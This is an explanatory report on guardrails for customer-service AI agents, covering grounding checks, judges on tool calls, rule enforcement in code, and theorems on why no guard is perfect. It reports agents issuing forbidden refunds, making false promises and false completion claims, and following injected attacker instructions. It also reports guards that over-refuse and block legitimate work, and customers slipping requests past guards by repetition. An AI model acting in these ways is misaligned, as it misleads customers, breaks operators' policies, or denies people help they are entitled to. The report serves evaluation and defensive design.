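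AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial version. The check gives each draft a grounding score, which measures whether the source text supports it, and a relevance score, which measures whether it answers the customer's question. The false refund rule should get a low grounding score. A correct summary of the baggage rules should get a high grounding score but a low relevance score, because it doesn't answer the question.

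The business chooses a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the software replaces any draft that scores below either threshold with a prepared message. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational replies. The right value depends on the version of the check, because the older version lowers the score for any information that isn't stated in the source, including reasonable inferences and friendly phrasing.

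NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether the draft follows from the evidence. In 2023 this was right 80% of the time on a test set in which half the answers were grounded. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* documents the current version, which blocks the draft if the judge's score is below 0.5 or if the judge uses up its tokens on reasoning before it reaches a verdict. If no documents are available, the toolkit can generate two extra answers and check whether they agree with the first, which is similar to semantic entropy but simpler. The business can then block an inconsistent answer or send it with a warning.

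A block can also lead to a handover. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* gives a customer-support example in which any draft with a trust score below 0.7 triggers an apology and a transfer to another agent. In one case, the draft said that the assistant couldn't provide a phone number but could help with questions. It scored 0.45, partly because the documents contained no contact details, so the guardrail blocked it even though it hadn't invented anything. An airline that blocks replies like this removes one of the honest options that kept the J.P. Morgan banking agent from fabricating.

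Some checks give a whole reply a single score, which can hide a serious error. *GSAR* (2026) describes a common method that splits the reply into statements and calculates the share that the source supports. If the airline's draft contains four correct statements about the booking and one false refund rule, it scores 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.7. *GSAR* criticizes such methods for giving every supported statement the same weight, whether the support comes from a database lookup or from general knowledge. The airline could stop the false refund rule from passing in this example by requiring every statement about money to pass separately.

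In tests, grounding checks are useful but make many mistakes. *HalluGuard* (2025) compared several by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing would score 50%. Two specialized checkers, Granite Guardian 3.3 and MiniCheck-7B, scored 76.5% and 77.4%, and the general-purpose GPT-4o scored 75.9%. On the part of the benchmark closest to an agent answering from documents, the specialized models scored between 82% and 84%.

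A newer paper, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), tested a checker that caught 86% of the unsupported claims it examined, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. An earlier step, which selected answers for checking, missed 203 answers in which human annotators had found a hallucination.

A good result on one set of documents also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of hallucinations on one dataset and 60% on another. The airline would have to choose its threshold using its own policies and past conversations.

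A model's internal activations may be a better guide to whether a reply is grounded than the verdict the model gives when asked. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read the documents, question and reply, then trained a simple classifier on that model's activations. The classifier separated grounded from ungrounded replies much better than the model's own verdicts did, by at least 0.166 in AUROC for all four models tested. Because the activations come from the separate model, a business can use this method even if it rents its agent's model through an API.

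### The judge on a proposed tool call

The agent might correctly refuse a refund in its reply and then try to pay it anyway, or call the refund tool without replying. A check on the text alone can miss this, so some guardrails review each tool call before the software runs it.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a judge that reads the proposed tool and its inputs, the tool's risk category, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. The judge returns a risk score, an explanation and one of three verdicts: allow, warn or block. The software can send the explanation back to the agent so the agent can revise its plan.

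The researchers tested this on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 400 scenarios about things like payments, health records and system administration. That made 1,600 runs for each type of check:

| Check | Unsafe runs | p-value compared with no check | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | | |
| Text only | 8.1% | 0.060 | 2.0% |
| Tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 0.027 | 2.2% |
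| Tool call, with a chance to revise | 7.1% | 0.007 | 1.7% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the check had no effect. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, checking tool calls produced a statistically significant improvement and checking text did not. But the difference between the two checks was tiny, with a p-value of 0.744. The experiment therefore supports checking tool calls but doesn't show that it works better than checking text.

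Whether checking text or checking tool calls worked better also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking text cut unsafe runs from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking tool calls cut them only to 6.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking text cut them from 9.6% to 8.8%, while checking tool calls cut them to 5.6%.

The published percentages are consistent with 1,000 runs with dangerous requests and 600 with legitimate ones. If that was the split, about 10% of the dangerous requests led to an unsafe action, and the rate in ordinary conversations would be far lower. Even the best check prevented only a third of the unsafe runs, but the agents completed about 70% of the legitimate tasks with or without it. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, so an outside test would be more convincing.

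Their results on rewriting text show a bigger drawback. They tried different ways to fix 426 replies that scored below the guard's threshold. When a special model rewrote the replies, 96.9% passed the threshold, but their usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Sending the original model an explanation of what was wrong preserved usefulness. On the five qualities that rewriting could improve, 86.6% of replies passed with this method, compared with 79.8% for simply trying again. Replies counted as fixed if they passed the same guard, so they weren't necessarily more accurate.

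A judge can also be so strict that the agent completes almost none of its legitimate tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested guards on legitimate tasks into which an attacker had inserted a malicious instruction. In their system, TRIAD, a guard can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". After an "update", the agent revises its plan using the guard's feedback, up to three times. They tested an existing guard, TS-Guard, in this system with a Qwen3-32B agent. When the attack was in the user's request, the agent refused 88.8% of cases and completed only 1.3% of the legitimate tasks. When the attack was in a tool's result, it refused 94.6% and completed only 0.6%.

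The guard didn't cause most of that failure, because this agent almost always followed the attacker when it had no guard and completed hardly any tasks then either. The cost is clearer with stronger agents. These are the shares of legitimate tasks that agents completed when the attack was in a tool's result:

| Agent | No guard | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 0.6% | 61.6% |
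| Kimi-2.5 | 57.7% | 30.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.4% | 13.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.4% | 52.3% | 72.8% |

Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard to use the "update" option. Across all four agents and both kinds of attack, it cut the attackers' success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised task success from 28.5% to 68.6%. TS-Guard blocked slightly more attacks in most of these tests, but often by stopping the whole task.

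Every case in these tests contained an attack, so a refusal rate of 90% doesn't mean that TS-Guard would refuse 90% of an airline's customers. The refusal rate also depended on how the software used the verdicts. In the system that TS-Guard's developers built for it, the same Qwen agent refused 45% and 51% of cases, though it still completed few tasks.

### Thresholds and wrongful blocks

In ordinary customer service, deviations are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrongful blocks than correct ones. Suppose the airline's agent has 100,000 conversations and deviates from its prompt in 1% of them. If a guard catches 90% of the deviations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other conversations, it stops 900 deviations, misses 100, and blocks 1,980 good conversations.

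Only 31% of the blocks are correct. In general, if $r$ is the share of conversations with a deviation, $c$ the share of deviations the guard catches and $f$ the share of good conversations it blocks, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

If 10% of the conversations contained a deviation, the same guard's blocks would be correct 83% of the time. As the agent improves and deviates less often, a larger share of the guard's blocks are false alarms. A guard that looks precise on a test set full of violations can therefore annoy many customers in service.

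A stricter threshold catches more deviations but also blocks more good conversations. The best setting depends on what happens after a block. If the software hands the customer to a human, a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, and the airline can use a strict threshold. If the software ends the conversation with a refusal, the 1,980 customers get no help. For a proposed refund, the software could hold the payment for review and let the conversation continue.

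The airline could also adjust the guard as it learns from mistakes. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, argue that a guard fixed before launch will be too permissive about new risks and too strict about actions that are normal in a particular business. Their system turns users' reports of wrong verdicts into written rules and gives each rule a confidence level:

$$\text{confidence} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)\big)$$

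Here $s$ is the number of cases that support the rule and $c$ the number that contradict it. $Q_\delta$ is a deliberately low estimate of how often the rule will be right, and a smaller $\delta$ makes it lower. With $\delta$ at 10% and no contradicting cases, a rule gets a confidence of 0.32 from one supporting case and 0.90 from twenty. One customer's report therefore can't easily change how the guard treats everyone else. The system uses separate thresholds for rules that allow something and rules that refuse it, so the airline could require more evidence before allowing a new kind of refund than before refusing one.

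### Adding a second guard

A second guard might catch some of the 100 deviations that the first one missed. How many it catches depends on whether the two guards make the same mistakes. If the second guard has the same error rates as the first, these are the results:

| Guards | Deviations missed | Good conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1,980 |
| Two, with independent errors | 10 | about 3,920 |
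| Two, with identical errors | 100 | 1,980 |

Adding a second guard would cut the misses by 90% but nearly double the wrongful blocks if the two guards' errors were independent, and would be a waste of money if their errors were identical. Real guards will usually fall somewhere between, because the deviations that fool one model tend to be subtle and could fool another. Verma and colleagues scored the same replies with a quick set of classifiers and with a language model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.456. The methods therefore overlapped only partly, although the correlation covers all the scores and doesn't measure how often both methods missed the same violation.

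The judge can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the airline uses the same model for both, the judge can misread the refund rule just as the agent did and approve the false reply. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) raised this concern about NeMo Guardrails, citing evidence that models are biased towards their own outputs. A different model may help, but less so if both learned from similar text.

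Using a different model won't help if both models rely on the same outdated refund page. The airline's guards will fail more independently if they check different things, such as one that compares the reply with the policy and another that compares the proposed refund with the booking record. A flight date check written in program code would fail in different ways from either of them.

The judge's verdicts can vary too. NVIDIA's sample code for its newest guard uses a temperature of 0.01, but rounding on a busy server can still move a score across the threshold. The wording of a reply can also affect its score. AWS advertises that the newer version of its grounding check gives more consistent scores to replies that mean the same thing, which implies that the older version's scores depended more on phrasing.

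If a guard's verdict on the same request varies, a customer may get a forbidden request through by repeating it. If the guard has an independent 10% chance of missing the request each time, a customer who tries seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding. Repeating the request would not help against a deterministic guard, but the customer could still rephrase it.

Even so, a check can greatly lower the error rate without being perfect or independent of the agent. In the example, one guard cuts the deviations that reach customers from 1,000 to 100. It stops 900 deviations but also blocks 1,980 good conversations, so it is worth having if stopping one deviation matters more than avoiding about 2.2 wrongful blocks. That is probably true for an unauthorized refund but may not be for an off-topic remark about tax.

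AWS's check has a setting that records what it would have blocked but lets the reply through. The airline could run a guard this way for a few weeks and have staff review a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations. This would give the airline its own figures for misses and false alarms before the guard affects any customer.

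## Guardrails that enforce fixed rules

A judge model might approve a refund for a flight the customer has already taken. Code that compares the departure time with the current time will reject the request however the customer words it, provided the booking record is right. But such code can only enforce conditions that somebody has stated precisely, which is hard to do for the sentences that make up much of a support agent's work.

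### How fixed rules stop a refund

If the customer who flew to Denver on Tuesday asks for a refund and the agent's model outputs an instruction to pay it, several kinds of rule can stop the payment.

The simplest of these guardrails limits the agent's permissions. An agent can use only the tools that the airline has connected, so if the airline wants humans to handle all refunds, it can leave out the refund tool. Permissions can cover data too. An agent that receives only the logged-in customer's records can't reveal another passenger's itinerary.

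If the agent does have a refund tool, the model requests it by writing the tool's name, a booking number and an amount. The software compares this request with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each can hold. An amount of "full" fails if the schema requires a number. The tool's code can then check the request against the airline's records, as in this simplified Python:

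```python
def refund(booking_number, amount, session):
    booking = database.find(booking_number)
    if booking.customer != session.customer:
        return "Error: this booking belongs to another customer."
    if booking.departure <= now():
        return "Error: refunds are possible only before travel."
    if amount > booking.price_paid:
        return "Error: the amount is more than the customer paid."
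    if not session.refund_confirmed:
        return "Error: the customer has not confirmed the refund."
    return payments.send(booking, amount)
```

Each "if" line checks a precondition, a condition that must hold before the tool acts. The Denver request fails the departure time check, and the tool returns the error message to the model.

These checks also depend on where their inputs come from. Here the customer's identity comes from the login, but in the guarded cancellation tool that Hong and colleagues built, the agent supplies the customer's ID and the code compares it with the ticket owner's. A confused agent could enter the owner's ID while serving someone else and pass the check. Similarly, the software should record a confirmation only when the customer presses a button. That would have prevented the unconfirmed booking changes in *Concordat*, where agents gave in to impatient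 customers.

*Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark with tasks such as opening accounts, uses four types of rule: one step must come before another, a value must be on an approved list, the records must be in a certain state, or an action is forbidden under a certain condition. To find violations, its software replays each run and checks every tool call against the records as they stood when the call was made. For example, if refunds are allowed only before departure, a refund paid on Monday for a Tuesday flight is proper, even though the same refund on Wednesday would break the rule.

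A state machine controls the whole sequence by dividing the job into stages, such as identifying the customer, finding the booking, checking eligibility and paying the refund, and listing the permitted moves between them. *Formal-LLM* (2024) describes an early version for agents, in which the model can choose only actions that are valid at the current stage. A state machine can withhold the refund tool from the model until the earlier stages are complete, instead of rejecting a premature refund request as a precondition does.

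Finally, the airline can write some replies in advance. After a cancellation, for example, the software could display a fixed summary with the booking details filled in, so the model cannot describe the cancellation wrongly.

### How much the rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how many of an agent's requirements such rules could cover. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, with no definition of "unsafe". Only five stated precise rules for everything an agent did, and all five tested agents with a fixed scope of tasks.

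They then classified the requirements in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench, in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. Most of these checks validated a tool's inputs, as the refund code does. The other five requirements, all medical, involved tracking the order of steps or the flow of information. The medical benchmark had no safety policy of its own, so the researchers had language models write one. Code could enforce 86% of the rules in the two benchmarks that came with them.

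In the last part of the study, the researchers ran agents with and without these rules in code. The system prompt always contained the full policy. The p-values are for the difference in tasks completed:

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
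| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | under 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | under 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

The guarded medical agent used the specific tools, so the last row compares two designs that differ in more than their guardrails.

The study reports violation rates of 20% to 78%. The 78% comes from tests in which a simulated user tried to manipulate a medical agent that had generic tools. When the agent had specific tools, the rate in those tests was 62%. In the ordinary tests, it was between 20% and 52%, although the researchers couldn't classify a further 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

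With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule. This result was guaranteed, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. If a programmer had misunderstood a rule, the test wouldn't have revealed the mistake. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, avoids this problem by looking for violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for an airline and 11 for a shop. That set was incomplete at first, and the researchers added two of the shop rules after an audit.

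Blocking tool calls could have stopped agents from finishing legitimate work, but task completion rose in every comparison. Only two of the increases were statistically significant. The airline test had just 50 tasks, and GPT-5 completed only one more of them with the guardrails. The results are good evidence that the guardrails don't make agents much less useful, and the voice assistant clearly improved.

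Hong and colleagues suggest that the gains come from error messages, because an agent that would otherwise have finished with a forbidden action learns why it failed and tries something else. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that blocking actions that broke an enforced policy improved compliance on τ²-bench and preserved task success.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, without any guardrails, also cut the share of airline runs that broke a rule, from 52% to 20%, and raised the number of completed tasks from 18 to 34. Adding guardrails to GPT-4o raised completed tasks only to 24. So an airline would complete more tasks by switching to the better model than by adding guardrails, but about one run in five would still break a rule that code could have enforced. Newer models may break fewer rules.

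### Guardrails that only sound rule-based

A product described as rule-based may still depend on a model's judgement. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls its three guardrails "lightweight, rule-based", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decision in all three. They check whether a proposed tool call has suitable arguments, whether the agent has skipped a necessary call, and whether the call is redundant. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to two retries before the software blocks the call and alerts a human.

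An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the benchmark's 580 scenarios without guardrails. With guardrails, it succeeded in 30 of those 151, or 20%. The guardrails wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had passed without them.

Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt without the guardrail, since the agent ran at its default temperature. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the guardrail, generated the scenarios and graded the results. The same error about a task could affect both its feedback and its grading, so it could count a wrong revised answer as correct. Its grades did match human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

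The study is therefore evidence for model-based checks on tool calls, but it doesn't show what fixed rules can achieve. Ordinary code could do some of the same work, such as rejecting a call with no customer ID or requiring an eligibility check before a cancellation, but deciding whether a call is irrelevant to the customer's request usually takes judgement.

### What the agent can still promise

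The refund code checks only the agent's tool call, so it can block the payment but can't stop the agent from writing, "I've approved your refund, and you'll have it within five days." The Denver customer would then wait for a payment that the code has blocked.

A test that checks only the database would miss this failure. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), success on τ²-bench depends on both what the agent tells the customer and the final state of the database.

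Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap in *Empty Commitments*. They define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that none of the agent's tools or software can carry out, such as "A colleague will call you back" from an agent that can't contact colleagues. They also counted false reports of completed actions, and promises that the agent could have kept by calling a tool but didn't.

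Researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other follow-up actions. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about what they could do later. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it also graded the responses, including its own. The researchers chose requests that invite promises, so the rates in ordinary support conversations would be lower. Even GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes promised an action without calling the tool that would have arranged it.

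Tang and colleagues' remedy combines a model with fixed rules. The model lists the promises in a reply, and code compares each one with the tools the agent has and the calls it has just made. With a different prompt, the same model checks the reply for other problems, such as false claims that something is done. An airline could use a model to spot that a reply promises a refund, then have code block the reply unless the refund tool has reported success. The code would be reliable, but the model could miss a promise. In their validation, the whole system agreed fairly well with human labels and tended to raise false alarms rather than miss failures.

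The study also tested simpler fixes. Telling the open-weight models when they would run and what they would remember nearly halved failures on impossible requests, but made no difference when the model had a scheduling tool. A stronger instruction to use the right tool or decline removed most failures but caused more unnecessary refusals than any other fix. Rewriting replies flagged by the checker removed even more failures and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

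Pre-approved text can prevent false promises without a model if it replaces the agent's whole reply. Once the refund tool returns its error, the software could display the airline's own sentence about refunds after travel. If the model can add text around that sentence, it can still make a false promise.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

Fixed rules might also make an agent's behavior more repeatable. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two small open-weight models with two tasks: calculating expected losses on a set of loans and classifying the clauses of a contract. In both tasks, the agent had to load, validate and process data, then write a report.

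Dhage first added a state machine with one permitted tool per stage, checks on each tool's output, and a limited number of retries. A later version also required the model to submit a plan listing each stage and its tool. Code compared the plan with the state machine and asked for a new one if they didn't match. The table shows how often the complete record of a run matched the most common record among 100 runs:

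| Task and model | No constraints | State machine and output checks | Plan check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Without the plan check, the constraints significantly improved repeatability in one case and worsened it in two, but nearly every run matched when the plan check was used. The paper's abstract gives 100% matching runs for all four cases, but its results give 98% for one. Mandl and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers can measure the effect of such controls.

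The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Dhage found that the agents already used the same tools in the same order and produced nearly the same outputs. The records differed mainly in how the model worded its plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. With the plan check, the software recorded the approved stages and tools instead of this free text. That change removed the variation from the record, and would have done so even if the agents had acted exactly as before.

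Task success was between 97% and 100% throughout, so the rules had little room to improve it. The stages had a fixed order and one tool each, so only one plan could pass, and an ordinary program could have written it. The results don't show whether checking a plan would help an airline's agent, which has to choose between looking up a policy, asking a question and handing the customer over.

With the plan check, the Qwen model finished 14% to 25% faster than with no constraints, but the Gemma model took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because its plans needed more corrections.

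### Letting the model vary before a fixed check

Mandl and colleagues think a business should allow variation where it does no harm. They propose letting the model work freely inside a bounded step, then checking the result before it takes effect. Until then, everything the model has produced is provisional. The check is

$$\text{accept } y \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

Here $y$ is the result of the step, $\pi(y)$ lists the properties of $y$ that matter to the business, and $C$ is the set of conditions those properties must satisfy. The business fixes $\pi$ and $C$ before the step begins, and the model can't change them.

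The agent could take any steps to arrive at a proposed refund, but the software would pay it only if the booking number, the amount and the customer's confirmation met the conditions in the refund code.

The paper's example is a coding agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. One run writes the check itself and passes. Another uses a software library that isn't on the company's approved list, so the exit check rejects it even though the code may work. A third passes with differently written code. The exit check covers only the requirements somebody thought to include, so if nobody has specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, two runs could treat such numbers differently and both pass.

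How strict the check should be depends on how easily the business can verify and undo the result. This table follows the paper's scheme, with airline examples added:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Accept automatically if the check passes: a seat change | Accept and review some cases later: a note on a customer's file |
| Irreversible | Check strictly before it takes effect: a refund payment | Require human approval or don't use a model: compensation for a ruined trip |

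This scheme works poorly for replies to customers. An airline can't take back a promise once a customer has read it, and code can't easily judge free text, so the table would require human approval for every message. An airline that wants its agent to reply without approval has to accept a less certain check, such as a grounding model, or restrict the agent to prepared texts when money is involved.

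Mandl and colleagues also want to let the model stop and ask for a review if it lacks evidence, because forcing it to give a result makes it more likely to guess. They have not tested the proposal, and they offer no general method for deciding which properties to check.

### How Salesforce combines scripts with free conversation

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for business agents that combines scripted steps with free conversation. The company's own accounts of it contain little measured evidence, but they explain the design in detail.

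Shrivastava (2026) acknowledges in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* that a prompt can't guarantee that an agent will verify customers before sharing order details. Salesforce's solution is a scripting language, Agent Script. The software always runs the logic lines in a script and sends the prompt lines to the model to interpret, as Salesforce explains in its *Agent Script Language Characteristics*.

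Salesforce uses a bank transfer as an example. The script asks for the two accounts and the amount, checks the amount against the transfer limit, and fetches the balance to check that there is enough money. It sets a variable called "validation_passed" to true only after these checks pass. Until then, the transfer tool isn't in the list of tools the model receives. The model handles the conversation around the checks, such as offering to transfer a smaller amount. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set the variable, since that would bring back the uncertainty the script is meant to remove.

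Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, suggest scripting the beginning and end of a conversation and leaving the middle to the model. A script could identify the airline's customer, the model could then work out what the customer needs, and another script could close the conversation. They recommend starting with a mostly unscripted agent and scripting only the parts where it behaves inconsistently.

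Salesforce's documentation also describes ways a script can fail. If the condition for a tool stays true after the tool has run, the model may call it again, so a refund script could pay the customer twice. Checks placed after the model's turn don't run if the model shows the customer a tool's output that the developer has marked as displayable. The model often chooses which part of the script handles a request, and the wrong choice could bypass a check. An airline can guard against all three failures by putting the essential checks, including one for earlier refunds, in the refund tool itself.

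The company's claims about fixed wording conflict. Kharrat and van Leuken show a legal disclaimer in a script and state that the model must output it word for word. But they mark it as a prompt line, and according to the language documentation, the model interprets prompt lines and decides how to respond. A business that needs exact wording should have ordinary software insert the text.

The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* presents the move towards scripts as a loss of confidence. It quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive at Salesforce, saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from language models and said it was using them more intentionally.

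### The costs of fixed rules

Someone has to turn a written policy into rules before a guardrail can enforce it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tested formally specified rules on τ²-bench, used software to draft rules from the written policies for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and people then corrected the drafts. This produced 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. That is a manageable amount of work, but the rules cover only the parts of the policies that checks on tools can enforce. Two of the rules were also stricter than the policies, so they could block actions that the business allowed.

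Writing rules can also require expert knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules that code could have enforced, because they didn't have a medical expert to specify details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Other requirements depend on meaning, which code can't reliably judge. The ones that Hong and colleagues couldn't enforce covered tone, invented information, some conversational procedures and common sense. In τ²-bench, for instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code could enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Taken literally, that rule would keep the tools blocked for a customer who wrote, "I want compensation for the delay."

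A rule about format can't establish that an answer is true. The airline could require every refund answer to contain a rule and a source. An answer that gave "within 90 days after travel" and "Refund policy, page 2" would pass. Code could confirm that page 2 exists and contains certain words, but a person or a model would still have to judge whether the page supports the answer.

Rigid rules can also make an agent less useful. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a support agent that recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's own customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, but then it couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce eventually fixed this by instructing the agent to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it represented Salesforce. This restored the agent's flexibility, but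 code can't enforce such an instruction. Rules that block replies can also leave an agent with no honest answer it can give unless they allow a handover, as the J.P. Morgan experiments showed.

Scripts become harder to maintain as they grow. Kharrat and van Leuken warn against putting 500 kinds of IT support request into one script, because each policy change could break another part of it. They suggest separate, fixed procedures for the most important tasks, with the model choosing among them.

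Even a single rule needs updating when the policy changes. If the airline began allowing refunds for 24 hours after departure and changed its policy page but not its code, the agent would correctly tell customers that they qualified, but the refund tool would reject their requests.

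## How much error guardrails leave

Computer scientists have proved that no guardrail can enforce certain policies perfectly, but the proof gives no error rate and depends on an assumption that real agents don't meet. An airline that wants to know how often its agent will fail with guardrails in place has to test it, and a convincing estimate takes more test conversations than many benchmarks contain.

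### What no guardrail can do

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a perfect guardrail can exist. It treats a policy as the set of all texts that the model must not output. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's output and always reaches a verdict of block or pass. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A guard can easily meet one of these requirements alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything.

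The theorem assumes that the model can produce every possible text, given the right prompt and random draws. Under this assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in a finite number of steps whether a text breaks the policy.

If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard can use it to decide whether a particular text is forbidden. They try prompts and random seeds until the model outputs that text, which it eventually will because it can produce any text. They then run the guard on the prompt and the text. This procedure decides the policy, so a policy that no algorithm can decide has no perfect guard.

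For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them to produce a perfect guard, which is impossible for such a policy. By the same reasoning, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

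A policy can be easy to state but undecidable, such as a ban on programs that would delete the customer database. For any calculation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the database. That program deletes the database only if the calculation finishes. A guard that always judged such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can. Similarly, no guard can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. A list of banned phrases, however, is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it perfectly.

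### What the theorem means for a support agent

Real models stop at a length limit, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A finite list of forbidden texts is always decidable, so a perfect guard exists in principle, but that doesn't mean anyone can build it. Somebody would have to sort the permitted replies from the forbidden ones, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{2500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

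A closed domain lets a business restrict the outputs much further. If the airline's agent can answer refund questions only with one of 40 approved texts, staff can check all 40 against the policy, though the agent could still send a customer the wrong one.

Actions are easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it checks every action before it happens and can stop it. The checks in the airline's refund tool work this way. They would fail if the agent had another way to pay customers, such as a voucher tool without the same checks, because those payments would bypass the monitor. Monitoring actions also doesn't help if the forbidden action is sending a certain kind of text, because the monitor then has to classify the text, as a guard does.

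Decidability isn't an issue for most of an airline's rules. A program can check whether a refund is allowed by comparing two dates. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule against rude replies until somebody defines precisely which texts count as rude. Guards make mistakes on such rules because the rules are vague or because models misread the conversation, and clearer rules and better models can reduce these mistakes.

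The theorem does mean that no vendor can truthfully promise a perfect filter for every policy. Amer and colleagues also prove that, if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no general algorithm can tell from a guard's code whether it blocks all of them, though an auditor can still prove that a particular guard does.

A guard that misjudges infinitely many texts can still make very few mistakes, because the agent may almost never write those texts. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple construction. If the airline lists enough likely replies to cover more than 99.9% of what its agent writes, a guard can pass the permitted replies on the list and block everything else. It never lets a forbidden reply through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one reply in 1,000. Such a guard exists for every policy, but building it requires knowing which replies on the list are permitted, and for free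 text the list would be impractically long.

A low average error doesn't protect the airline from people who search for the gaps. If a share $\alpha$ of conversations comes from attackers, who get a forbidden reply past the guard with probability $\sigma$ at a cost of at least $\lambda$ each time, then

$$\text{expected loss per conversation} \geq \alpha\sigma\lambda$$

If one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time, and each success costs the airline $500, the airline loses at least 10 cents per conversation on average. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a requirement about a text's meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates, the pattern of use that rate applies to, and the kind of attacker it assumes.

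### Whether models have to invent things

Guardrails would have less to catch if models invented less. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often some models generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala later generalized this bound with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala make these assumptions:

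- Each training document contains at most one such fact, and all of them are true.
- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- The training data give no hint about which of the statements they don't contain are true.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The bound is also highest for a calibrated model. A model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text.

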